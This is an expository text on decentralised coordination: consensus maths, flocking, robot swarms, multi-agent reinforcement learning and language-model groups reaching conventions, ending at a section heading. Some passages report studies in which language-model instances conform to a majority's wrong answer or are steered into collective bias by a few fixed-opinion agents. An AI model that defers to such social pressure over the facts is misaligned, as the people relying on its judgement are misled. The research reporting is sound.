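The ring is slow because a figure from the far side has to pass through hundreds of agents, each of which mixes it with other figures. Doubling the size of the ring makes agreement take four times as long.

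The star is fast but tolerates almost no delay, because its hub reacts to 999 differences at once. If every other estimate is one tonne above the hub's, the hub's estimate rises at 999 tonnes per unit of time. With a delay of 0.0016 units, it rises by about 1.6 tonnes, well past the others, before the hub starts responding to the change. Olfati-Saber and colleagues conclude that engineers who want agreement should avoid giving any agent very many links.

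A few long links greatly speed up agreement. In *Ultrafast Consensus in Small-World Networks*, Olfati-Saber started with 1,000 agents on a ring, each linked to its ten nearest neighbours. Agreement on this ring takes about 460 time units. Randomly rewiring the links, without adding any, raised λ₂ more than 1,500-fold, which cuts the time to about 0.3 units. The longest tolerable delay hardly changed. If a depot can keep in touch with only ten others, some of them should be on the other side of the region.

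λ₂ also indicates how well a network survives failures, because the number of agents whose loss can split it is never smaller than λ₂. The star falls apart if the hub fails. In the random network, at least four agents have to fail before any of the rest lose contact with one another.

### What different weights change

If every agent reacts half as strongly to each difference, all the eigenvalues halve. The network then tolerates twice the delay but takes twice as long to agree. A designer can therefore trade speed for delay tolerance, but the shape of the network determines how quickly it can agree at a given tolerance.

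Suppose messages take one minute, and the agency sets each network's weights so that this delay is half the limit. Disagreement then shrinks by a factor of e in about four minutes in the random network, 21 hours in the star and three months in the ring.

Each agent can instead divide its reaction by its number of links, so that it moves towards the average of its neighbours. This removes the star's problem with delay. Its largest eigenvalue falls from 1,000 to 2, so it tolerates a delay of 0.79 and still needs only one time unit. But each agent's starting value is now weighted by its number of links, and the hub has half of all the link ends. If the hub holds 100 tonnes of water and every other depot holds 10, they will agree on 55 tonnes, although the true average is 10.09.

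The depots can correct this by averaging two figures instead of one. Each depot starts the first figure at its stock divided by its number of links, and the second at 1 divided by its number of links. Dividing the first result by the second gives the true average.

A hub that acts as a director can instead collect all the stock figures, average them and send back the result, which takes two message delays plus the time to read the reports. The star's poor result therefore applies to a hub that behaves like any other neighbour, not to central command in general.

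Real links also fail and recover, as when a flood cuts a cable and a crew repairs it. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse proved in 2003 that agents can reach agreement even if the network is never fully connected, as long as the links that work at some time during each successive period would together connect everyone. With their averaging rule, however, the agreed value depends on which links worked when, so one can know in advance only that it will lie between the lowest and highest starting values. That is good enough for choosing a time for a radio call, but not for measuring the region's water.

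### Flocks

Birds in a flock have to agree on a velocity while their movements keep changing who is near whom. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, who worked in computer animation, produced realistic flocks from three rules. Each simulated bird avoids collisions with its neighbours, matches their velocity, and stays close to them. Matching velocity means averaging speed and direction with neighbours.

The physicist Tamás Vicsek and his colleagues reduced this to a simpler model in 1995. Points move at a constant speed, and at each step every point takes the average direction of all the points within a fixed distance, plus a random error. If the errors are small, the points end up moving the same way. If the errors exceed a threshold, which depends on how densely the points are packed, they never settle on a common direction. There is no leader in either case, so at a given density, whether a leaderless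 group becomes orderly depends only on how accurately its members copy one another.

Matching velocities can't hold a flock together if its members start too far apart. Once two groups are out of range of each other, no link joins them, λ₂ is zero, and each group settles on its own direction. Olfati-Saber found in 2006 that flocks following Reynolds's rules typically break up when they start from scattered positions, but stay together when each member also steers towards a common destination. Like the commander's intent, the destination is a small amount of information that every member has from the start, and it can keep the group together when messages between neighbours can't.

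### Formations that drift

A line of vehicles can keep every gap almost right and still lose its overall shape. In *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011) simulated 100 vehicles subject to small random disturbances. Each vehicle adjusted its speed using only the positions and speeds of the ones directly ahead and behind. The distance between neighbours stayed well controlled, but the whole line slowly stretched and shrank because small errors in many gaps added up and no vehicle could measure the total.

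The average squared error in a vehicle's position increases with the cube of the number of vehicles, so doubling the line makes the typical error 2.8 times as large. Bamieh and colleagues proved that no other local rule of this kind can avoid such growth unless the vehicles correct more strongly as the line grows. If each vehicle also measures its own speed against the planned speed, the average squared error grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles. If each vehicle knows its planned position too, the error stops growing.

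Vehicles can each have a planned position without receiving orders if they share a timetable and can measure their own location. Each vehicle still controls its own braking and acceleration. Engineers have long known that large formations need some shared information of this kind, such as the leader's position broadcast to every vehicle.

Depots that average their stocks have a similar difficulty, because trucks keep loading and unloading while the estimates spread. For simple averaging with constant random disturbances, the average squared deviation from the group's mean is

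(1/2n) × Σ 1/λ,

where the sum runs over all the eigenvalues except zero. With disturbances of strength 1, the typical deviation comes to about 6.5 in the ring of 1,000 agents, 0.7 in the star and 0.24 in the random network.

This formula also shows why λ₂ alone can be a misleading measure of agreement. In a three-dimensional grid, λ₂ approaches zero as the grid grows, so removing an initial disagreement takes longer. Yet the deviations under constant disturbance stay within a fixed limit, because only a few patterns of disagreement decay slowly. In a two-dimensional grid, the deviations grow slowly, with the logarithm of the number of agents, and in a line they grow without limit.

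### Language models that follow the majority

Agents often have to choose between options they can't average, such as two radio channels. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether populations of language model instances settle on one of two meaningless options without a director. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

Half the instances start with one option and half with the other. At each step, the program picks an instance at random, shows it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asks which option it supports. The instance has no memory of earlier steps and no instruction to agree with the others. Each instance gets about ten turns on average. The options are the letters k and z, and the program keeps swapping them at random to cancel any preference for one letter.

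With 50 instances, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

Nine of the ten models fitted the same curve, which physicists also use for magnets. Let m be the share of instances choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. The chance that an instance picks the first option is

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the *majority force*. At β = 0 the instance chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it follows the majority.

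Suppose 60% of the instances have chosen k, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next instance picks k with 55% probability, and the majority tends to shrink. If β is 1, the probability is 60%, which just about maintains the majority. If β is 2, the probability is 69%, and the majority tends to grow. A group therefore needs a β above 1 to develop a lasting majority.

Unanimity requires a larger β. When nearly everyone agrees, an instance still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 instances and 3.5 for 1,000.

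Larger groups need a stronger majority force to agree, but for most models the measured force became weaker as the list of choices got longer. The largest group that can be expected to agree in a reasonable time is the one where the measured force just equals the force required. This limit was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's force was still well above the required level at 1,000, the largest size in the study. When 150 instances of Llama 3 70B had to split up after each failure to agree, they kept dividing until the groups were small enough to reach agreement.

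The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is less certain than the others because the researchers timed only one run with 1,000 instances. A group that misses the threshold can still mostly agree. For example, a thousand instances with a β of 2 would settle at about 980 against 20. That much agreement is enough for choosing where to hold a meeting, but not for choosing which side of the road to drive on.

All these models are from 2023 and 2024. The limit rose steeply with a model's general ability, so current models can probably agree in larger groups. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) describes how to study such groups at any size with little compute, by replacing each instance with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand real answers. He used six models for his version of De Marzo's test.

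Other recent tests are less encouraging. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked instances to agree on a number when none had a reason to prefer any particular one. Even without faulty or hostile members, the groups did not reliably reach a valid agreement, and larger groups did worse. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen or reverse the instances' individual biases or create new ones, and that these effects don't change smoothly with group size. So the results of a test with 50 instances may not hold for 1,000.

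### When each agent sees only its neighbours

In De Marzo's experiment every instance sees every other, which is the most favourable network shape for agreement. But with 1,000 instances and ten turns each, the instances read about ten million choices to settle a question that a director could have settled with 999 messages.

With fewer links, following the majority can fail where averaging would succeed. Suppose 1,000 depots form a ring, and each adopts the most common option among itself and its two neighbours. If the northern depots use one radio channel and the southern depots another, every depot has at least one neighbour on its own channel, so none ever switches. Averaging on the same ring would be slow, but it would eventually bring every depot to the same figure.

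*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports the same kind of deadlock among language model agents that choose colours on a network. When agents running on Mistral Large failed to agree, most of them had neighbours who mainly shared their colour. A few kept switching without changing the overall pattern. Letting the agents write privately to one neighbour, instead of only to all their neighbours at once, made agreement across the whole network less likely.

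### Agreeing on something correct

Agents can reach perfect agreement on a wrong answer. In the averaging procedure, a single agent that never changes its estimate eventually brings everybody else to its own value. If one depot's stock figure is stuck at zero because of a software fault, the whole region ends up believing that the average depot has no water. Olfati-Saber and colleagues therefore distinguish mere alignment, in which any common value will do, from computing a particular value such as the average. The second needs every agent to cooperate. (Two stuck agents with different values prevent even alignment.)

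Language models have a similar weakness. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up experiment by De Marzo and others in which models had to say which of two lines matched a third. On their own, the models always answered correctly. When the prompt claimed that a group of other participants had chosen the wrong line, the models began to choose it too. They did so more often when the other participants were described as scientists or judges than when they were described as children.

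In another follow-up, groups of 50 instances sometimes settled on a position that went against their members' leanings. A few agents with a fixed opinion could also push a group into such a position, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed those agents.

Following the majority can still be a good way to find the truth if everyone forms their own judgement first. Suppose 101 depots each have a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a dam will hold, and their errors are independent. If they all write down their judgements before voting, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the first three announce their views and everyone else copies the majority of those three, the group is right only about 65% of the time, even though it ends up just as unanimous. Copies of one model may well make the same errors, in which case the vote helps less.

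In an interview with Öz (2026) for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo was careful not to claim too much. He regards the ability to agree as one basic ingredient of teamwork, and doesn't think his experiment proves that agents are ready for complicated joint projects. The experiment had no right answer and no reward, and all the instances had the same information. He expects adding goals or rewards would make coordination easier. But options with meanings can make it harder. When the two options were "yes" and "no" instead of letters, the models were so biased towards "yes" that the majority curve no longer fitted.

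A relief plan also needs more than a shared choice, because the depots usually have to do different things. They could agree on a list of which depot supplies which town, but somebody would still have to write a good list, and a depot that knows a bridge is closed would have to object even if the other 999 had accepted the list.

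## What robot swarms have shown

Experiments with robots test local rules under conditions that the equations for consensus mostly leave out, such as weak motors, noisy sensors and lost messages. A *robot swarm* is a group of robots that coordinate without a director. Under the strict definition in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018), each robot has its own computer, sensors and means of communication. The robots can observe one another and exchange information, but no robot, base station or person sends them commands while they work.

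### Fleets that follow a script

The largest groups of drones aren't swarms by this definition. In June 2026, 33,615 drones flew at once over an airfield in the Chinese province of Sichuan and drew a giant panda and other pictures in the sky. PCWPlus' *33 ezer drónból rajzolt óriáspandát az égre Kína* reports that Guinness officials confirmed the record on site. In February, the company EHang had set a record by flying 22,580 drones in the city of Hefei. BGR's *China Shatters Another World Record With The Largest Drone Show Ever Performed* gives the category as the most drones airborne "from a single computer". Vásárhelyi and colleagues excluded earlier shows by Intel and EHang from their definition because the drones followed paths programmed in advance or obeyed a central controller.

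To compute such paths, a designer can draw each picture as a set of points and use software to assign each drone to a point in the next picture. One simple method is to use the pairing with the smallest sum of squared distances. Suppose A is the arrow from one drone to another in the first picture, and B is the arrow between the same two drones in the second. If A and B pointed more than 90 degrees apart, swapping the two drones' destinations would reduce the sum. The dot product A·B is therefore never negative in the best pairing.

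Now let all the drones fly in straight lines, leaving and arriving together. After a share s of the flight, the arrow between the two drones is (1 − s)A + sB, and its squared length is at least

(1 − s)²|A|² + s²|B|².

If the drones are at least a distance d apart in both pictures, they stay at least d/√2 apart on the way from one to the other. Drones 2 metres apart in each picture thus stay at least 1.4 metres apart. The designer adds a margin for wind and positioning errors.

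A script is central command with all the decisions made before take-off. This avoids queues and delays during the show, and a failed drone usually leaves only a dark spot in the picture. DroneXL (2026) reports that about 25 drones failed to lift off in Hefei, roughly one in 900. But a script can't respond to surprises, such as a road that closes during the day.

### Finding rules for a chosen result

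The designer of a swarm also wants a particular overall result, but can program only the individual robots. Suppose the designer wants 100 robots to form a ring. The rule "stay one metre from your nearest neighbour" is easy to write, but a grid or fifty separate pairs would satisfy it as well as a ring would.

Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, describe finding rules that produce a given result as an inverse problem. Researchers understand it even less well than predicting what a given set of rules will produce, which is already hard. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, write that even experienced researchers often need long trial and error to develop one new behaviour. Two behaviours that work separately may be difficult to combine, and a change in the surroundings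 can affect the group in ways that are hard to predict.

### A thousand robots form a shape

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard avoided much of this difficulty by giving every robot a picture of the result. They built 1,024 small robots called Kilobots, which slide across a table on vibrating motors and communicate by reflecting infrared light off its surface. A Kilobot can communicate with others up to 10 centimetres away, about three times its own width. It can estimate its distance from a neighbour by the strength of the signal, but can't tell the neighbour's direction.

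The robots start in a tightly packed group. A person places four seed robots beside it to mark where the shape should begin and which way it should face. The seeds send out a number, and each robot adds one before passing it on, so every robot can estimate its distance from the seeds. Robots on the outer edge detect their position by comparing numbers with their neighbours. A random selection of them then starts to move around the edge of the group towards the seeds. Random selection prevents the congestion that would occur if they all left at once.

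When a moving robot comes near the seeds, it works out its coordinates from its distances to at least three robots that already have theirs. It compares these coordinates with the picture and keeps following the edge until it is inside the shape. It then keeps moving until it is about to leave the shape or is next to a stationary robot with the same number. There it stops for good and serves as a reference point for later arrivals, so the shape grows in layers.

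The full group formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours. Both runs, and 11 with fewer robots, finished without human help. Slow robots caused traffic jams, though, and others accidentally pushed waiting robots out of place, which created sharp corners that caused more collisions. Small errors in position also added up, so the finished shapes were slightly warped. When about 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time, but the robots packed together differently.

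A robot whose motor has failed could block the robots behind it. It has no sensor for its own movement, but it can detect that its distances to its neighbours aren't changing as they should. It can then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it. Without these checks, rare faults would have stopped runs that lasted for hours.

People chose the shape, the program and the starting point. The robots worked out which robot went where, which was easier because the picture showed only the outline and any robot could take any place inside it. *Technical Problems With "Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm"* (2017) objects that the group was only partly self-assembled, since a person had to place the seeds. That is a fair objection to the term, but the seeds were four stationary robots that gave the thousand others a shared frame of reference, like a map grid, and couldn't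 direct them.

### Builders that follow traffic rules

In TERMES, a termite-inspired system by Werfel and colleagues, robots build a structure out of bricks while climbing over it. A computer first turns the desired structure into a map that gives the final height of each stack of bricks and the direction in which robots may travel between neighbouring stacks. To do this, it searches for a set of one-way routes without loops that lets robots reach and leave every stack while climbing up or down at most one brick at a time. The search either finds such a set or establishes that none exists. It takes exponential time in the worst case but is usually much faster.

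The map doesn't tell any robot which brick to place. A robot carrying a brick adds it to a stack only if all of these conditions hold:

- The stack is below its final height.
- Every neighbouring stack that leads to it is higher or already finished.
- Every neighbouring stack that it leads to has the same height, unless the planned heights differ by more than one brick, in which case no robot will ever cross between them.

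The robot then moves forward and places the brick on the stack it has just left. Suppose two neighbouring stacks have one brick each and should both end up two bricks high. Adding a brick to the first leaves a step of one brick, which robots can still climb down. If the second site were still empty, the same brick would leave a drop of two bricks and block the route.

Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following these rules will complete the structure, as long as each action succeeds. The robots need no messages about the building plan, since each one chooses its next action based on the bricks already in place. Biologists call coordination through changes to the surroundings *stigmergy*. Because all the robots follow the same rules, a robot can also infer from the stacks beside it where more distant bricks must be. A shared program therefore replaces some communication,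 but a single misplaced brick can make the inference wrong.

The hardware was less reliable than the proof might suggest. Werfel and colleagues had three robots and 48 bricks. In a four-hour test, one robot built a three-brick staircase ten times. It succeeded in all 36 attempts to pick up a brick and in 27 of 30 attempts to attach one. However, a person had to put it back on the ground and reset it six times, or once for every five bricks on average, for reasons that included dust on a sensor, an unreported low battery and a fall. A person also reloaded the bricks. Two filmed runs with all three robots, lasting 23 and 31 minutes, had no errors.

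In this case, a central computer solved most of the coordination problem before construction began. The robots decided the order of work and which robot would place each brick, which would otherwise have required constant updates from a director.

### Flocks outdoors and in a forest

Vásárhelyi and colleagues wanted to produce a way of moving, so they couldn't compute their rules from a drawing. They adapted Reynolds's rules for flocks, using virtual walls instead of attraction to keep the drones together. The closer two drones are, the smaller the difference in velocity the rules allow, because a drone needs room to brake. At a constant deceleration a, removing a speed difference of v takes v²/(2a) metres. At 4 metres per second squared, a drone needs 8 metres to remove a difference of 8 metres per second and 128 metres to remove a difference of 32 metres per second.

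The rules contain 11 adjustable numbers, such as the distance at which drones start to repel each other. The researchers set them with an evolutionary search, which tries many combinations and produces new ones from the most successful. For each flight speed, the search ran 15,000 ten-minute simulations, or about 104 days of simulated flight. This took between two and six days on a supercomputer. To the researchers' surprise, a gentle repulsion that starts far away worked better than a strong one at close range.

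But the best settings in simulation weren't safe enough to fly. The score rewarded both density and avoiding collisions, so the search produced settings that kept the flock tight but allowed an occasional crash. The researchers therefore increased the repulsion by hand and accepted a looser flock.

With these changes, 30 drones flew together outdoors for 10 to 15 minutes at 4 to 8 metres per second, at the same altitude and within virtual walls. In 2018 this was the largest outdoor flock of its kind. The drones stayed at least about 5 metres apart, even though their satellite positions could be wrong by 2 or 3 metres and messages could drop out for about a second.

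In simulations of 100 drones flying at 32 metres per second, a one-second communication delay meant that a neighbour had moved 32 metres from its last reported position. These runs had three or four collisions on average. The collisions disappeared when the researchers shortened the delay, provided that the drones could communicate far enough. Very large flocks have another problem when the front drones slow down at a wall, because those behind press towards them, as in a panicking crowd.

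The drones decided for themselves when to turn, but people had set the rules, the speed and the boundaries, and a central computer had done most of the parameter tuning. Vásárhelyi and colleagues say the parameters need tuning again for every new system.

ScienceAlert describes how Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest in 2022, past branches and bushes and over uneven ground. Each drone mapped its surroundings with a depth camera. Ohio State University's *Watch a Swarm of Drones Autonomously Track a Human* explains that the drones shared this information, so one with a blocked path could use its neighbours' observations to find another route. The drones could also follow a person walking through the forest, and if one lost sight of the person, others continued the pursuit.

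People chose the formation and the person to follow, while the drones found the route. Zhu and colleagues mention this system as an example of partly centralised, partly decentralised navigation, with a pattern of collaboration fixed in advance. The flight is good evidence that small drones can handle real obstacles together, but weaker evidence about what a group can do without any central element.

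### Leaders that the robots can replace

In *Self-organizing robots* (2014), Nagpal, who worked on both the Kilobots and TERMES, said that people may eventually want "something in between" central control and full decentralisation, and that her team had shown what was possible at the decentralised extreme.

The system built by Zhu and colleagues is an arrangement of this kind. Its robots form a temporary hierarchy under a leader, which the researchers call the brain, and any robot can replace any other of the same type. The hierarchy forms as follows:

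1. Every robot runs the same program and starts as the brain of a group of one. It has a map of the formation it should build.
2. When two groups meet, their brains compare a measure of quality, such as the number of robots in each group. The brain with the lower score gives up its role and becomes a subordinate of the other. If the scores are equal, the choice is random.
3. The brain divides its map among its direct subordinates. Each of them recruits robots to fill its part, then divides that part further.
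4. Observations travel up the hierarchy one level at a time, and each robot can combine and compress them before passing them on. Movement instructions travel down the same way. The brain therefore never communicates with all the robots directly.
5. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same map and mission.

The amount of central control can change during a mission. A robot can go around a small obstacle by itself while the brain keeps the group moving in the right direction. The brain can also split off a rescue team, which gets its own brain, searches for a missing robot and later merges with the main group. In another test, the group came to a wall with two openings. Robots that could see an opening voted according to its size, and the first robot to propose the winning opening became the new brain.

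Zhu and colleagues tested up to 12 real robots, a mix of small drones and wheeled ground robots, and simulated larger groups. In one set of 50 simulations with 65 robots, each robot had a two-in-three chance of failing, and the brain could fail too. The remaining robots reorganised every time. After all wireless communication stopped for 30 seconds, the group recovered, leaving at most three robots behind.

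The system has its own weaknesses. The ground robots had no sensors for the mission and relied on what the drones saw, so the loss of a drone could cut off the robots under it. Larger swarms also failed more often. When the task was only to assemble the formation, every run with up to 125 robots finished in time, but about 5% of runs failed with between 125 and 220 robots, and about 20% failed with 220 to 250.

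These failures happen partly because each robot responds to movements its superior has already made, so errors grow along the chain. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the brain could send its planned path instead of only its current velocity, so that subordinates know where the group is going before they have to react. Overloaded communication doesn't seem to explain the failures, because the data each robot handled hardly rose as swarms grew beyond 50 robots.

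The relief agency could use a rule like the one for merging groups to decide which of two directors stays in charge when a broken link is restored. Replacing a failed director would be harder than replacing a failed robot brain, though, because a new brain needs only a small map and a mission.

### From uniform tasks to varied ones

Most of these experiments used interchangeable robots, which makes failures much less harmful. If 1% of the Kilobots in a shape fail, the shape loses about 1% of its area. But suppose a delivery needs ten different trucks, such as a crane, a tanker and a refrigerated lorry, and each has a 1% chance of breaking down. If one breakdown stops the delivery, almost 10% of deliveries fail.

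Separate goals also make coordination harder. In *Coordinated dense aerial traffic with self-driving drones*, Balázs and Vásárhelyi (2018) studied drones that share airspace without flying as a flock, and they consider smooth traffic much more complicated than synchronised flight. A flock has a common goal, so conflicts arise mainly at walls and obstacles, whereas drones in traffic can get in one another's way even where there are no obstacles.

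Research on uniform groups has continued. *Memory-Efficient 2D/3D Shape Assembly of Robot Swarms* (2025) is about reducing the memory robots need to assemble flat and three-dimensional shapes. *A Centralized Planning and Distributed Execution Method for Shape Filling* (2025) describes robots that separately carry out a central plan. This division of labour is close to the one in TERMES and suits tasks whose target is known beforehand.

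Reacting to an unknown situation is a different problem. Rubenstein told National Geographic in 2014 that he eventually wanted robots to form a bridge when they reached water, as fire ants do, without first receiving a picture of one. He said roboticists didn't really understand how to do this. He has since worked on shapes that adapt to local changes, but adapting a shape is easier than working out that a bridge is needed.

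Zhu and colleagues list scheduling and vehicle routing among the tasks that centralised systems can already do well but that researchers don't know how to do with a strictly self-organised group of robots. Much of a relief agency's work is scheduling and routing. AI instances may not need a director for these tasks, though, because a language model, unlike a Kilobot, can read a neighbour's plan and explain its own. The swarm results apply most directly to the parts of the operation where trucks are interchangeable, such as keeping a safe distance on a crowded road or filling a warehouse in whatever order the trucks arrive.

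## Trained together, acting apart: learned conventions

The designers of robot swarms wrote most of the rules by hand, but agents can also learn rules together by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to favour actions that led to high rewards. Researchers who train a team this way often use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning program has access to the true state of the world and to what every agent observes and does. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations.

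A relief agency could train its depots on simulated floods. The simulator tracks every truck, so it can detect when Depot 14 wastes a delivery because Depot 15 has already sent one. Depot 14 can't know this when it acts, but over thousands of simulated floods it can learn habits that make such clashes rare. It can then follow these habits in a real flood without asking a director.

### How QMIX turns a team's reward into separate choices

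The reward goes to the whole team, yet each agent has to learn from it which of its own actions were good. The simplest method lets each agent learn alone and treat the others as part of its surroundings. But the others are learning too, so the surroundings keep changing and the learning may never settle. The program could instead learn a value for every combination of the agents' actions. But ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion combinations, and knowing the best combination wouldn't tell an agent how to choose when it can't see what the others see.

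QMIX, an algorithm from 2018, lies between these extremes. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it in full. Each agent a has a neural network that estimates a value Qₐ for every action open to it, based on what that agent has seen and done so far. During training, a *mixing network* combines the values of the chosen actions into one value for the team, Q_tot. The combination has to satisfy

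∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a,

which means that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. Suppose every agent picks the action with its own highest value. In any other combination of actions, each agent's value is the same or lower, so the team's value can't be higher. The agents therefore find the combination with the highest Q_tot without consulting one another.

Training repeats these steps:

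1. The agents act in the simulator. Each usually takes the action it values most, but sometimes a random one, so that the program also learns about the alternatives.
2. The program stores what happened and picks a random batch of past episodes to learn from.
3. For each moment in these episodes, the mixing network computes Q_tot. Its weights can't be negative, which guarantees the condition above. Other networks read the full state of the world and set these weights, so an agent's value can count for a lot in one situation and very little in another.
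4. The program compares Q_tot with a target, y = r + γ max Q′_tot. Here r is the reward the team has just received, max Q′_tot is the highest team value available at the next moment, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is easy to find because the program can look up each agent's best action separately.
5. The program adjusts all the networks to reduce (y − Q_tot)².

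After training, the designer can throw away the mixing network and let each agent keep only its own.

An earlier method, the value decomposition network, simply added up the agents' values. Rashid and colleagues compared the two in a small game in which the first agent chooses between two tables of payoffs. One table pays 7 whatever the agents do. The other pays as follows:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
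|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to take the second table and both play B. But no sum of two separate values fits this table. The closest fit gives 6.5 for two Bs, so the older method took the safe 7. QMIX learned the correct value and earned 8.

QMIX's condition also prevents it from representing some payoffs exactly. If the 0 in the table were a 2, agent 1 should play A when agent 2 plays A, and B when agent 2 plays B. No single ranking of agent 1's actions is right in both cases, although QMIX still finds the best pair of actions in this example. The method is least exact where one agent's best action depends most on what another is doing at that moment, as when two crews must both go to the same site.

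Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX in 14 battles from the video game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each of up to 27 units. An agent could see only a limited circle around its unit and couldn't tell whether a teammate outside that circle was far away or dead. On average, QMIX won more often than the three other learning methods tested on all 14 battles.

MADDPG, from 2017, gives each agent a *critic*, a network that evaluates the agent's actions during training using information about all the others, while another network chooses the actions. It also suits competing agents and continuous actions such as steering, but each critic's input grows with the team. MAPPO, from 2021, uses a critic that estimates how well the team will do from the current state, and trains the agents with a widely used general-purpose learning method. Later variants of QMIX tried to loosen its condition.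 *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives better combinations of actions more weight in training, and MAVEN gives all the agents a shared signal at the start of each episode so that they can commit to one plan. People building teams of language models mostly no longer use these algorithms, but the habits that agents form when they train together still matter.

### Two habits that work equally well

Suppose trucks from different depots often meet on a narrow flood bank, where two can pass only if both keep left or both keep right.

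| | Other truck keeps left | Other truck keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| One truck keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| One truck keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Where drivers keep left, doing so is a *convention*. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention if almost everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked about as well if everyone had expected it instead. Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A trained agent may not have expectations in this sense, but training has fitted its actions to partners who follow the same habit.

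If an agency trains its depots together, they will settle on one side and their trucks will always pass safely. A second agency may settle on the other side and do just as well. When the two work in the same flood, their trucks will block each other every time they meet, and neither agency could have predicted this from its training results. With ten such choices, each equally likely to go either way, two separately trained groups will agree on all ten in one case out of 1,024.

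Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game of ten levers to show how agents trained separately can fail to coordinate. Two players who can't communicate each choose a lever and earn its payoff only if they choose the same one. Nine levers have a payoff of 1 and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine. Agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. More training doesn't help, because each group already scores perfectly with its own partners. Agents paired with strangers would do much better to choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that a stranger can single out.

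Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, finds the tenth lever by changing the training partner. An agent normally trains with a copy of itself, which is called *self-play*. Under Other-Play, the copy has its labels shuffled at random, wherever shuffling leaves the game itself unchanged. The agent looks for a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

E[J(π, φ(π))],

where J is the average score, φ is a random relabelling, and E averages over all the relabellings. "Always pull lever 3" scores badly because lever 3 may be lever 8 for the partner. The tenth lever keeps its identity because no other lever pays 0.9.

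### Hanabi with partners and with strangers

Most research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks in order, one for each colour, and can score up to 25 points. A player can use one of the team's limited hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. Agents that train together easily turn these hints into a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean that the partner should play the first card from the left.

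Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using three random starting points for each of four network designs. They then compared the score each agent got when playing with its training partner to its average score when playing with the other agents from the same method. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether its own cards were playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
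|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in the first column. But the plain self-play agents lost nearly all of their score when paired with partners they had not trained with. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffled the five colours separately for each player, so a code that relied on a particular colour was useless in training.

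Card prediction helped more than Other-Play did on its own. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards instead of on a code.

Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents it had not trained with but that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its score with similar agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

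Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on interchangeable labels, and the designer has to list those labels beforehand. Some agents still learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works however the colours are relabelled. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that, with three players, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 points with their training partners and 17.36 with strangers. The paper's own method trains agents to interpret a partner's moves as if the partner had followed a fixed, simple policy, so a hint at first means only what it literally reveals. Agents trained this way had a much smaller gap between their scores with partners and with strangers.

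Researchers have since tested agents with partners that differ more from them. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) tests agents with some partners that signal mainly by colour and others mainly by rank. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) pairs an agent with 40 partners that were never trained to play with strangers. In another game, Yokai, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) pairs Other-Play agents that differ in details of their programming as well as their random starting points. That is closer to what happens when a company replaces one version of its software with the next.

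### Language models that settle on a name

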